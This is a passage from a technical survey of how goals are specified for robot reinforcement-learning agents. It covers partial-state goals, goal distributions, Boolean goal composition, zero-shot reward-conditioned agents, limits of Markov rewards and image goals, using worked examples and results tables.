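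Including GCDL also narrows the average gap between GS-HER and the fixed-variable scheme. It is the only one of the five algorithms that did better on manipulation with GS-HER (70.6%) than with variables fixed in advance (54.8%). The other four averaged 51.1% with GS-HER and 62.0% with fixed variables. Among them, the gap is largest for GCIQL, which scored 55.2% with GS-HER and 74.0% with fixed variables. Fixing the variables in advance is probably better for a user who will only ever make one kind of request.

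The clearest losses are in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a given place. Success fell from 82% with full-state goals to 54% with GS-HER's default queries when using GCIVL, and from 61% to 30% when using GCIQL. Leaving the legs out of the goal can't be the cause, because fixing the goal to the robot's location raised success to 91% with GCIVL and 65% with GCIQL. The losses must come from training on many queries at once or from the particular queries used. Vélez García and colleagues mention that training on mixed queries may cause interference. The choice of queries also seems to be part of the explanation, since the named groups raised success from 28% to 69% with CRL and from 44% to 73% with GCBC. But they raised it only to 34% with GCIQL, so better queries don't solve the whole problem.

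Vélez García and colleagues conclude that GS-HER helps most on tasks where fixing the variables in advance also helps. This holds for the cubes, the scene and PointMaze, but not for AntMaze, where fixing the variables added about 25 percentage points and the default queries lost about 6.

### One trained model, seven requests

The official tests use only one kind of request in each environment, so they don't show whether a user can change which state variables count as the goal after training. Vélez García and colleagues tested this with GCIQL and a single cube. They kept the trained model fixed and varied the request, taking most of the target states from recordings that the agent had not trained on. Each request had 100 test episodes, with the same starting conditions and targets for every method. For yaw (rotation about the vertical axis), the test allowed an error of up to 20 degrees.

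| Request | Full-state agent (%) | GS-HER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93 | 100 |
| Cube yaw | 58 | 57 |
| Cube position and yaw | 52 | 29 |
| Cube position in the air | 65 | 99 |
| Gripper position | 78 | 98 |
| Gripper position and yaw | 72 | 99 |
| Gripper position, yaw and opening | 59 | 85 |

An agent whose goal variables were fixed in advance also scored 100% on cube position, but it would need retraining for each of the other requests. The full-state agent can attempt all seven, because a state that matches the whole reference state also matches any part of it, but GS-HER is much better at moving the gripper and at holding the cube in the air.

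GS-HER is weakest on the cube's orientation. Putting a cup on a shelf with its handle facing outwards corresponds to the "cube position and yaw" row, where GS-HER succeeded 29% of the time and the full-state agent 52%. GS-HER scored 100% on position alone and 57% on yaw alone, so if the two were independent, it would score about 57% on both together. One reason for the shortfall may be that an attempt counts as a success if the state passes the test at any moment. A cube that turns through the right angle while being carried passes the yaw test even if it lands at a different angle, but the combined test requires the right angle and the right position at the same time. The comparison is also rough because the position targets came from different sources. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that combined requests may suffer from gaps in the data or from interference between the active variables.

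### What happens to the inactive variables

These success rates don't depend on what the robot does to the inactive variables. In the four-number example, the query that leaves out the gripper can be satisfied whether the robot has let go of the cube or is still squeezing it.

How much the choice of goal variables matters depends on what else goes wrong. *LeCompass* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored a simulated robot on a cube task in two ways. The usual test requires the cube to come within 4 cm of its target at some point. A stricter test also requires the robot to release the cube and the cube to stay in the target area afterwards. Over 1,000 ordinary attempts, the robot passed the usual test 86.9% of the time and the stricter one 86.0%, so the usual test was a good guide. The researchers then forced the gripper open while the robot was carrying the cube, and switched off the routine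 that lets it pick the cube up again. The robot still passed the usual test in 397 of 1,000 attempts, but passed the stricter one in only 58. The usual test alone would therefore overstate how often the robot coped with the disturbance by a factor of nearly seven.

An agent may also exploit a variable that the goal leaves out. In the pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the goal did not include the box's rotation, and the arm learned to move the box by both pushing and rolling it. Rolling does no harm to a solid block, but it could break wine glasses packed in a box.

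Agents can also learn from human movement how to fill in what the goal leaves open. *InterPrior* (Xu, Schulter and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to handle objects, using a mask to select which body parts, object properties and points of contact belong to the goal. During training, the network also had to reconstruct the hidden parts of the goal from context, so it learned how people tend to move the rest of the body when, say, one hand reaches for a chair. Xu and colleagues then improved the policy with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to what it had learned by imitation, because reinforcement learning alone often drifts towards unnatural movements that exploit the reward. *AnyBody* (2026) describes a similar controller for humanoid robots that accepts target positions for any chosen points on the body. Its success rate stayed above 93% even when the user specified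 a target for only one wrist. In both systems the unspecified joints move in ways that are plausible for a person, which is a better default than whatever is fastest, although human movement data can't show whether a particular user minds which hand holds a cup.

With GS-HER, users can activate the variables they care about. To keep a drawer where it is, they would copy its present position into the reference state and mark it as active. The drawer's target would then stay at that starting position. In Eppe and colleagues' method, masked elements take the current value at every step, so if the drawer moved, its target would move too.

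Each variable protected in this way adds a condition to meet, and the result for cube position and yaw suggests that even one extra condition can hurt performance. The method also works only for variables that are in the state. The 28 numbers in the cube environment describe only the robot and the cube, so if there were a vase next to the cube, none of the 268 million possible queries could specify that the robot should leave it alone.

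## Goals as probability distributions, and what goal sets cannot express

A mask makes a state variable count fully or not at all, but a user may want something in between. For example, they may want a cup near the middle of the shelf with its handle turned roughly outwards, and care more about the cup's position than the handle's direction. *DisCo RL* (distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning; Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) allows this by representing the goal as a probability distribution over states.

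The agent earns more reward in states that are likelier under the goal distribution. To be exact, its reward at each time step is the logarithm of the current state's likelihood, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ log p(sₜ; ω) ]

where ω is the list of numbers that describes the distribution p. The policy takes ω in place of the usual goal g.

The probabilities only determine how much reward the agent gets in each state, so the agent doesn't try to visit states in proportion to their likelihood. If the distribution gives one state a probability of 95% and another 5%, an agent that can easily reach either will go to the more likely one and stay there.

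The simplest family of distributions is the Gaussian, or bell curve. For one variable with mean μ and variance σ², the log-likelihood is −0.5(s − μ)²/σ², plus a term that is the same for every state. Missing the mean by 2 lowers the log-likelihood by 2 if the variance is 1, but by only 0.02 if it is 100. The variance therefore sets how much a variable matters. If every variance is tiny, only states very close to the mean score well. As the variances approach zero, the distribution shrinks to a single point, which corresponds to a full-state goal. If some variances are so large that the distribution is nearly flat over those variables, the goal is partial. Variances in between give each variable its own weight.

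### An item near a box

With several variables, the Gaussian reward is

r(s; ω) = −0.5 (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ lists the means and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each variable varies and which variables vary together. Nasiriany and colleagues use covariance to express relations. Their example is a robot that packs items into a box, where each item's position relative to the box matters and its position in the room does not.

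Suppose the item and the box can each be anywhere on a line, so a state is a pair (item, box). The reward −0.5(item − box)² depends only on the gap between them. The table compares this reward with two goals that use fixed coordinates, each with a variance of 1 for the variables that count towards the goal.

| State | Item near box | Both at 2 | Item at 2, box anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
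| (5, 5) | 0 | −9 | −4.5 |
| (2, 5) | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

The relation gives (2, 2) and (5, 5) the same score. The single goal state (2, 2) gives (5, 5) the lowest score in the table, even though the item and the box are in the same place. The partial goal gives the maximum score to (2, 5), where the item is far from the box.

Strictly speaking, this relation is the limit of a sequence of Gaussians, because its likelihood never falls as the item and the box move along the line together. A true Gaussian can come close. For example, if the box's position has a mean of 2 and a variance of 50, and the difference between the item's position and the box's has a variance of 1, then (5, 5) scores −0.09.

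Unlike a mask, this does not require adding the distance between the item and the box to the state. But the penalty always grows with the square of that distance, so a Gaussian cannot express that a user would be equally happy with the item anywhere within 3 units of the box. It deducts 4.5 points at a distance of 3.

### Writing any reward as a distribution

Nasiriany and colleagues prove in three steps that goal distributions in general have no such restriction. For any reward r(s) that depends only on the state, some goal distribution leads to the same best policy as that reward.

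1. Define p(s) = exp(r(s)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r) over all states. Every value of exp(r) is positive, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms, which gives log p(s) = r(s) − log Z.
3. Since log Z is the same for every state, subtracting it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

Suppose there are three states, worth 10 (A), 7 (B) and 0 (failure) to the user. Then Z = e¹⁰ + e⁷ + e⁰ ≈ 23,124, and the probabilities are about 95.3%, 4.7% and 0.004%. Their logarithms are −0.05, −3.05 and −10.05, which are the original values minus 10.05. If the reward also depends on the action, the designer can add the previous action to the state and use the same proof.

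The third step needs every episode to have the same length. In the example, the agent loses 10.05 points at every step, so it would have a strong incentive to end the episode early if it could, even by failing. The sum Z must also be finite, which it is on a table with edges.

A goal set is a special case in which the distribution has only two probability levels, compared with three in the example above. With a reward of 1 inside the set and 0 outside, each state inside is e (about 2.7) times as likely as each state outside.

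The proof covers all distributions, but a neural network needs a goal of fixed size. Describing an arbitrary distribution over a million states would take 999,999 numbers. Designers therefore choose a family of distributions that a short list of numbers can describe, and this choice determines which rewards a user can ask for. Suppose a user wants a cup at either end of a shelf, at 0 or at 10, and a designer fits a single Gaussian to both positions. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25. The middle scores 0 and the ends score −0.5, so the agent will put the cup in the middle instead of at an end.

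Nasiriany and colleagues tested three families of distributions. A single Gaussian can express weights and relations between variables, but it has only one peak. A mixture of four Gaussians can have four peaks, so it can express "at either end of the shelf", which a mask cannot. The third family uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each state into a few numbers and reconstruct the state from them. The goal is a mean and a variance for each of those numbers. This can describe complicated sets of images, but a person could hardly write such a goal by hand, because the numbers have no obvious meaning.

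### Fitting a goal to examples

Users can avoid writing the numbers by supplying example states in which the task is complete. This takes less work than demonstrating the task, since they don't have to show how to reach those states. A program finds the distribution in the chosen family that makes the examples most likely. For a Gaussian, this distribution has the same mean and covariance as the examples. With the autoencoder, the program fits a Gaussian to the compressed examples.

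A variable that hardly changes across the examples gets a small variance and therefore a large weight. Suppose a user records 30 examples of a cup on a shelf. The cup's position along the shelf has a standard deviation of 20 cm, while the drawer below is almost shut every time, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Under the fitted goal, moving the cup by 10 cm lowers the score by 0.125 points, and opening the drawer by 10 cm lowers it by 200. The user may insist on a shut drawer, or may just have happened to shut it before recording. The examples look the same in either case, so another hundred with the drawer shut would not show which is true.

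This ambiguity can also help the user. If a vase stands in the same place in every example, the fitted goal penalizes moving it, even if the user never thought about the vase. The same applies to every other state variable that is constant across the examples. This can protect something valuable or overspecify the goal, depending on how the user chose the examples.

Using few examples also produces accidental relations. A state with 28 variables has 378 pairs of variables. Even if all the variables were unrelated, about 19 pairs would show a correlation above 0.36 in a sample of 30, and each would look like a relation the user wanted. Nasiriany and colleagues reduce this problem by setting entries of Σ⁻¹ between −0.25 and 0.25 to zero. This also removes any variable that is unrelated to the others and has a variance above 4, so the result depends on the units. If a variable has a standard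 deviation of 20 cm, its variance is 400 in square centimetres and the program would ignore it. Measured in square metres, the variance is 0.04 and the program would keep the variable.

### The DisCo experiments

DisCo agents learn with a version of hindsight relabelling. The program takes a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt and makes it the mean of a new goal distribution. It draws the distribution's covariance at random from those it has already used.

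Nasiriany and colleagues tested whether agents could learn from 30 to 50 example states in simulation, with a different family of distributions for each task:

- With a single Gaussian, a robot arm had to put a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks.
- With a mixture of four Gaussians, a cursor in a flat world had to move an object to any one of four places.
- With the autoencoder, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed place using only images of 48 by 48 pixels, which also contained visual distractions. The autoencoder had trained on 5,000 random images beforehand.

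The researchers compared DisCo with VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to tell the user's examples from states the agent has visited, and rewards the agent for reaching states that look like the examples. They also trained an agent on the true reward as an upper limit. Over five runs, DisCo consistently did better than VICE and often matched the agent trained on the true reward. VICE often failed to learn. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that VICE's developers had used hundreds or thousands of examples, so the comparison shows that DisCo needs fewer examples but is weak evidence about which method is better when there are plenty.

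Another experiment split long tasks into steps, such as putting four blocks into a box one at a time. For each block, the researchers supplied 30 to 50 pairs of states. One state in each pair was the final arrangement, and the other was a state in which that block was already in its final place. They fitted a Gaussian to the pairs and used it to work out a goal for any new final arrangement. For a single coordinate, the calculation is

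mean = μ₁ + (Σ₁₂ / Σ₂₂)(s_f − μ₂), variance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂² / Σ₂₂

where s_f is the coordinate in the desired final arrangement. The subscript 1 refers to the intermediate state and 2 to the final one, so Σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two.

Suppose final positions have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. In the examples for the red block, its intermediate position equals its final position plus noise with a variance of 0.01. If the user now wants the red block at 8, the goal for that block has a mean of 5 + (9/9)(8 − 5) = 8 and a variance of 9.01 − 81/9 = 0.01. The blue block's intermediate position is unrelated to its final one, so its goal has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. The program treats a goal this broad as irrelevant, and so infers from the examples that this step concerns only the red block.

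DisCo completed more of these steps than VICE or an agent trained with hindsight experience replay to reach the final arrangement directly. It also completed more steps in two similar tasks, one of which was assembling shelves on a pole. The comparison with hindsight experience replay is uneven because that agent had no examples of the intermediate steps, which Nasiriany and colleagues expected to slow its learning. Splitting the task also means that the goal for moving the blue block leaves out the red one, so the agent isn't penalized for knocking the red block out of place.

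### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

A user who already has two goals may want states that satisfy both. Averaging the two rewards doesn't achieve this. If each goal pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, a state that meets only one of them still earns 0.5, and the agent may settle for it if it is nearby. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, define the combinations differently. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for ending an episode in a given state under two tasks, then:

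- "task 1 or task 2" has the reward max(r₁, r₂)
- "task 1 and task 2" has the reward min(r₁, r₂)
- "not task 1" has the reward (highest + lowest) − r₁, using the highest and lowest rewards that any task gives for that state

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these operations obey the usual laws of logic if each final state earns one of two values. They also show how an agent that has learned the separate tasks can carry out any combination of them without further training.

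Ordinary value estimates are not enough for this, because they give only the return from the best available goal, which is usually the nearest. Suppose one task is to reach the kitchen or the hall, and another is to reach the hall or the study. An agent near the kitchen and the study has learned high values for both tasks, but neither value gives any information about the hall, the only room that satisfies both. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train the agent to estimate a separate value for every possible final state. During training, the agent receives a large penalty if it ends up in a state other than the one it was aiming for.

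In the table below, each step gives a reward of -0.1, and ending in a room that satisfies the task gives a reward of 2. The kitchen is 2 steps away, the hall 6 and the study 3.

| Task | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: kitchen or hall | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.3 | kitchen |
| 2: hall or study | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | study |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 | hall |
| 1 or 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | kitchen |
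| not 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.7 | study |

The agent computes the last three rows from values it has already learned. For "1 and 2", it takes the smaller of the two values in each column and goes to the room with the highest result. For "not 1", it also needs the values for a task that every room satisfies and a task that no room satisfies.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses the example of a rat to show why an agent should combine goals before it decides how to act. The rat knows the best route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route for the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to form the combined goal and work out a new route.

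A set of n suitably chosen tasks has up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations, which is 16 for two tasks and 65,536 for four. In a grid of four rooms, an agent that has learned "either top room" and "either left room" can carry out all 16. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method in a video game where the agent collects objects.

Their proof assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the tasks differ only in the reward for the final state. They report that breaking these assumptions does little harm in practice. The second assumption still limits what "not" can mean. "Not on the wet floor" rules out ending on the wet floor but not crossing it on the way, unless the state records the crossing.

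With more than two reward values, the agent can still compute the combinations correctly, but they no longer follow the rules of logic. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and a state earns 7 for some task. It then earns 3 for "not" that task, and therefore 3 for the task and its opposite together, even though no state should satisfy both. The combinations follow logic only when goals are yes-or-no, and every combination of goal sets is another goal set.

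### When the right goal depends on the odds

The user in the earlier example values A at 10, B at 7 and failure at 0. The robot has one attempt and reaches B 95% of the time when it tries, so B is worth 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 on average. If attempts at A succeed 80% of the time, A is worth 8 and the robot should try it. If they succeed only 60% of the time, A is worth 6 and the robot should choose B. The two options are equal when attempts at A succeed 66.5% of the time.

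The next table shows what the user gets from an agent that maximizes its chance of ending in the goal set, with no reward for speed.

| Goal | Value if A succeeds 80% of the time | Value if A succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| {B} | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| {A, B} | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Rewards of 10, 7 and 0 | 8.00 | 6.65 |

No goal set gives the best result in both columns. Under {A, B}, the agent always chooses B, because a 95% chance of success is better than 80% or 60%. To pick the right set, the user would have to know the robot's odds before asking. With rewards of 10, 7 and 0, the agent can make the right choice from its own estimate of the odds.

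A ranking would not be enough either, because the choice depends on how much better A is than B. If B were worth 5, it would still rank between A and failure, but its average value would be 4.75, so the robot should try A even at 60%.

A goal set also treats all failures alike. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal, an agent that never moves and one that walks into the fire have failed equally. Suppose a failed attempt at A breaks the cup, which the user values at −20, while a failed attempt at B does no damage. At 80% odds, A is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 and the robot should choose B, but the goal set is still {A}.

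The user could ask the agent for its odds and then choose a goal. That is reasonable for a single important decision, but less so for a robot that makes hundreds of choices a day. Suppose the odds for A are 80% on half of the attempts and 60% on the rest. Always asking for A averages 7.00, and always asking for B averages 6.65. An agent that knows the three values and chooses between A and B on each attempt averages 7.33.

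Adding the result of a lottery to the state turns this into a goal-reaching problem. At the end of each episode, reaching A always wins the lottery, reaching B wins it 70% of the time, and failure never wins. The agent's goal is to win. If trying A succeeds 80% of the time, it gives a 0.8 chance of winning, while trying B gives 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the agent correctly tries A. If trying A succeeds only 60% of the time, its chance of winning falls to 0.6, and the agent correctly tries B.

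Researchers have proved more general results of this kind. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Bertsekas with showing that one can turn reward problems into equivalent goal-reaching problems. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, cite a similar conversion by Zheng and colleagues but warn that the larger state space it needs may be hard to design. So the limits of goal sets apply to sets of ordinary states, such as arrangements of a kitchen. In the lottery, the user still has to supply the values 10 and 7, which now appear as chances of winning.

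### Agents that accept a whole reward function

Another approach, called zero-shot reinforcement learning, is to train an agent that accepts any reward function in place of a goal. The agent first explores or studies recordings without rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to act well on it with no further learning or planning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) carried out an early systematic test of such agents in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*

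The agent can separate where a policy leads from how good those places are. For each policy, it estimates how often it will visit each state, counting later visits for less. It then multiplies each state's estimate by that state's reward and adds up the results to get the policy's value. In the example above, "try A" at 80% odds leads to A with weight 0.8 and to failure with weight 0.2, while "try B" leads to B with weight 0.95 and to failure with weight 0.05. With rewards of (10, 7, 0) for A, B and failure, the values are 8 and 6.65, so "try A" is better. The agent can reuse the same estimates for the goal set {A, B}, which corresponds to the rewards (1, 1, 0). The values are then 0.8 and 0.95, so "try B" is better.

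Real environments have too many states and policies for a complete table. The method that did best in the tests, called forward-backward representations, compresses the table as follows:

1. During training, one network (F) learns to summarize where each action leads, and another (B) learns to summarize each state. Multiplying the two summaries gives an estimate of future visits to that state.
2. When a reward function arrives, the program multiplies each sample state's reward by its summary B(s) and averages the results. This produces a list of numbers z, usually 50 of them.
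3. In each state s, the agent takes the action a for which F(s, a, z), multiplied by z, is highest.

When the goal is a single state g, z is B(g), so these agents can also pursue ordinary full-state goals. If they learned the visits perfectly, they would act optimally for every reward function. But with 50 numbers, they can be exactly right only for a limited family of rewards, much as a fixed family of distributions limits DisCo.

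Touati and colleagues tested 11 methods on 13 tasks, including reaching places in a maze and making simulated bodies walk, run and flip. They compared each method with a standard algorithm trained on the same recordings for one specific reward. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of that algorithm's performance on average, and 85% with the best of three sets of recordings. The next best method reached 74%. The researchers say that the experiments were small and that every action in them had a predictable result, so the tests left out the kind of uncertainty that makes the choice between A and B difficult.

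In all the tests except the maze, the agent learned what to do from 10,000 sample states, each labelled with a reward. A program can produce these easily if someone has already written the reward function, but a person could not label that many by hand. By contrast, DisCo needed only 30 to 50 examples of success.

### The case for keeping to goals

Wantlin and colleagues argue that agents may do better if they don't try to handle every reward function. They observe that a single goal state can summarize many useful tasks. Their agent practises without rewards, repeatedly choosing a state it has rarely visited as its next goal. Afterwards it watches one demonstration, infers the demonstrator's goal, and pursues that goal itself.

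Wantlin and colleagues compared their goal-based agent with one that uses forward-backward representations, testing how well each imitated a demonstrator. In most tests, the demonstrator was an agent with a goal, such as a place for a simulated four-legged robot to walk to. The goal-based agent earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward in every environment. To find out why, the researchers gave both agents the last state of the demonstration as the goal, so that neither had to infer it. The forward-backward agent still earned only a small fraction of the goal-based agent's reward. They conclude that, with the same training time, learning to reach goals is easier than learning to maximize every reward.

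Forward-backward agents can misinterpret demonstrations because they infer that a state is rewarding if the demonstrator spends a lot of time in it. Suppose a demonstrator starts in state 1 and tries to reach state 2, but each attempt to move succeeds only half the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, state 1 accounts for two thirds of the discounted time and state 2 for one third. The forward-backward agent therefore infers that the demonstrator prefers state 1 and stays there. The goal-based agent avoids this mistake because it accounts for how hard each goal is to reach.

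A discount factor of 0.5 is unusually low. At a more typical 0.95, the same mistake would occur only if each attempt succeeded less than about 5% of the time. But goals that take 20 steps or more to reach are common, so the problem also arises outside toy examples.

The strongest evidence for goals comes from three tasks that were not designed around goals. Wantlin and colleagues used ordinary reward functions to train demonstrators that made the four-legged robot run forward, jump or flip. The goal-based agent still lost less reward when imitating them than the forward-backward agent did. To make this possible, the researchers let goals include the speed and rotation of the robot's body as well as its position, so that "run forward" can become a goal such as moving at a certain speed.

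These results support using goals to summarize what a demonstrator was doing, because an agent that considers fewer possible explanations is more likely to find the right one. But an imitator does not have to choose between a risky A and a safe B for the user. A demonstration that reaches A doesn't show whether B would have been acceptable, or at what odds B would have been the better choice. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions don't amount to reaching a goal, and suggest richer goals, including language, as future work.

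### What rewards cannot express

Reward functions have limits too. The standard kind, a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and the next state). Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every policy in the set score higher than all others.

This example has the same structure as one of theirs. A robot lays a red or blue napkin at the first seat, then a red or blue napkin at the second. The user wants the colours to match, but the state records only which seat the robot has reached. For red-red to score higher than red-blue, the reward at the second seat must be higher for red than for blue. For blue-blue to score higher than blue-red, it must be higher for blue than for red. These two requirements contradict each other, so no reward function can express the request.

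Adding the first napkin's colour to the state solves the problem, since the robot can then earn a reward for matching it. A richer state removes both this limit and that of goal sets, provided that someone knows what to add.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are probably stranger than the tasks people give robots, so the experiment does not show how often a real user would encounter this problem.

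### Comparing goal languages

Abel and Ho compare many ways of stating goals by separating their form from their meaning, as linguists do with sentences. The form of a goal is what the agent receives, such as a number for each state or a logical condition. Its meaning is the preference between policies that the goal conveys. Two goals with different forms can have nearly the same meaning, such as "eat out less" and "cook at home more". Abel and Ho suggest that the second may be easier to plan for, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

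They compare what each language can express with what Markov reward can express. They rate temporal logic as more expressive because it adds operators for time. A user could ask the robot to shut the drawer before it moves the cup, even if the state doesn't record the order of events. They also rate risk-sensitive and lexicographic goals as more expressive. Risk-sensitive goals can penalize a gamble for its risk as well as for its effect on the average outcome. Lexicographic goals put one concern strictly ahead of another, so a user could rule out any added risk to the vase, no matter how much time it would save.

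Abel and Ho rate logical conditions on states, the kind of goal BDDL uses, the same as Markov reward. This rating makes sense only as an upper limit, because a single condition can only give a reward of 1 or 0.

They also report a result by Bowling and colleagues (2023) on exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for rational choice under risk, and a fifth axiom about how preferences behave over time. A user who values A at 10, B at 7 and failure at 0, and cares only about the average value, satisfies the first four axioms.

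These comparisons concern what a user could state in principle. In practice, a user can express the difference between A and B in a reward function only if they can put numbers on it. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and colleagues' observation that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A household robot would need hundreds of such penalties, and with the wrong ones it could make worse choices than with a simple goal set.

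## Goals given as images

A user who doesn't know a cup's coordinates can put the cup on the shelf, photograph it, and give the robot the photograph as its goal. The user doesn't have to list state variables or write predicates. The robot can compare the photograph with the current view from its own camera, but it needs some way to measure how different the two pictures are.

Comparing the goal image with the agent's current view pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose a white cup stands in front of a plain dark wall. Once the cup is more than its own width from its position in the goal image, the pixel difference is the same whether it is 20 cm away or a metre away, so a robot that moves the cup closer gets no sign of progress. Most systems therefore use an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an encoding. The agent encodes both images and chooses actions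 that shrink the distance between the two encodings.

### Practising with imagined pictures

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) described an early system of this kind in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. Their agent, RIG, learns as follows:

1. The robot moves at random and saves images from its camera, 10,000 of them for most of the simulated tasks.
2. A variational autoencoder, the kind of network that DisCo RL later used, learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers z.
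3. The robot practises. For each attempt, the program draws a random encoding z_g that resembles those of the saved images, and this becomes the goal. Nobody has to take a photograph, which is why Nair and colleagues call these goals imagined.
4. After each action, the robot receives the reward −‖z − z_g‖, the straight-line distance between the two encodings with a minus sign.
5. The program relabels past experience, using new imagined goals for half of the examples and states that the robot reached later in the same attempt for the other half.

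After training, the user supplies a real photograph, and the encoder turns it into z_g.

Nair and colleagues tested RIG on a real robot arm that had to push a puck to the position shown in a photograph. Training used only camera images and took about 25,000 time steps. Over 15 attempts, the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent that used hindsight experience replay and pixel differences.

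Images also make it easier to handle a varying number of objects. A list of state variables usually has a fixed length, but an image can show more or fewer objects with the same number of pixels. In simulation, Nair and colleagues trained an agent with two pucks on the table and then tested it with zero, one or two. It did as well as before, and they didn't have to change its input format.

### Planning towards a photograph

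RIG has to practise in the place where it will work. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) introduced V-JEPA 2-AC, which chooses actions by predicting their results and can do so in a room it has never been in. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden parts of a video. Its predictor then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to learn how a robot's actions change the encoding. These recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

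The encoder divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and describes each cell with 1,408 numbers, so an encoding has about 360,000 numbers. An action is a change in the gripper's position, rotation and opening. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It encodes the current camera image as z and the goal image as z_g.
2. It draws a batch of random candidate plans, each consisting of one or more actions.
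3. For each plan, the predictor estimates the encoding ẑ that would result.
4. It scores the plan by ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Lower is better.
5. It draws new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

Replanning lets the robot correct its mistakes. In one test, the gripper had to move 10 cm, but the best-scoring move was about 5 cm in the right direction. The robot can cover the rest in later steps.

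Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings, using a single uncalibrated camera. The table compares it with Octo, a robot policy that they trained further on the same collection of recordings, using hindsight relabelling with goal images. Each figure averages 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) |
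|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15 | 75 |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 10 | 65 |

With so few attempts, small differences in the results mean little. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing each object than at grasping it, even though picking up an object requires grasping it. But its advantage over Octo on most of the tasks is too large to be due to chance.

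The last two tasks each needed three goal images, showing the object first in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The program switched to the second image after four steps and to the third after another ten. If a planner has only the final image and looks one step ahead, it may not select the action of reaching for the cup, because that action may not make the view any more like the goal. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

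These extra images remove much of the convenience of a photograph. To make the first one, someone has to put the robot's gripper around the cup, which is part of the job the user wanted the robot to do. *EpicWorldModel* (2026), which presents another planner, raises the related concern that a goal image may give the agent information it would not have in real use.

V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to camera position. It must infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the arm, and the arm's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all of their experiments. Newer planners keep the same basic loop. *RoboJEPA* (2026), for example, describes a system with a predictor trained on a much larger mixture of robot recordings, but cautions that its results are not directly comparable with those of V-JEPA 2-AC.

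### Too much and too little in one photograph

Suppose a user photographs a cup on a shelf at noon and gives the picture to a robot in the evening. The user only wants the robot to put the cup away empty, without damaging anything else.

| Part of the scene | In the photograph | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | On the shelf | On the shelf |
| Robot arm | Raised, on the left | Anywhere out of the way |
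| Light | Midday sun | No preference |
| Newspaper | On the counter | Left where it is now |
| Inside of the cup | Hidden | Empty |
| Vase | Outside the frame | Intact |

As a goal, the photograph specifies both too much and too little. If the robot has to match everything visible, it must raise its arm, put the newspaper back on the counter, and wait for the sun to return. But the photograph also matches a state in which the vase is broken. An opaque cup looks the same from the side whether it is empty or full of hot coffee, so the photograph does not specify the cup's weight or temperature either.

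Moving the camera back would bring the vase into the frame, along with the chairs, the curtains and anything else nearby. The cup would also take up less of the picture. If it covered 16 of the 256 cells in V-JEPA 2-AC's grid, it would cover about four from twice the distance, and its position would have much less influence on the score. A close-up gives the cup more influence but leaves out more of the room.

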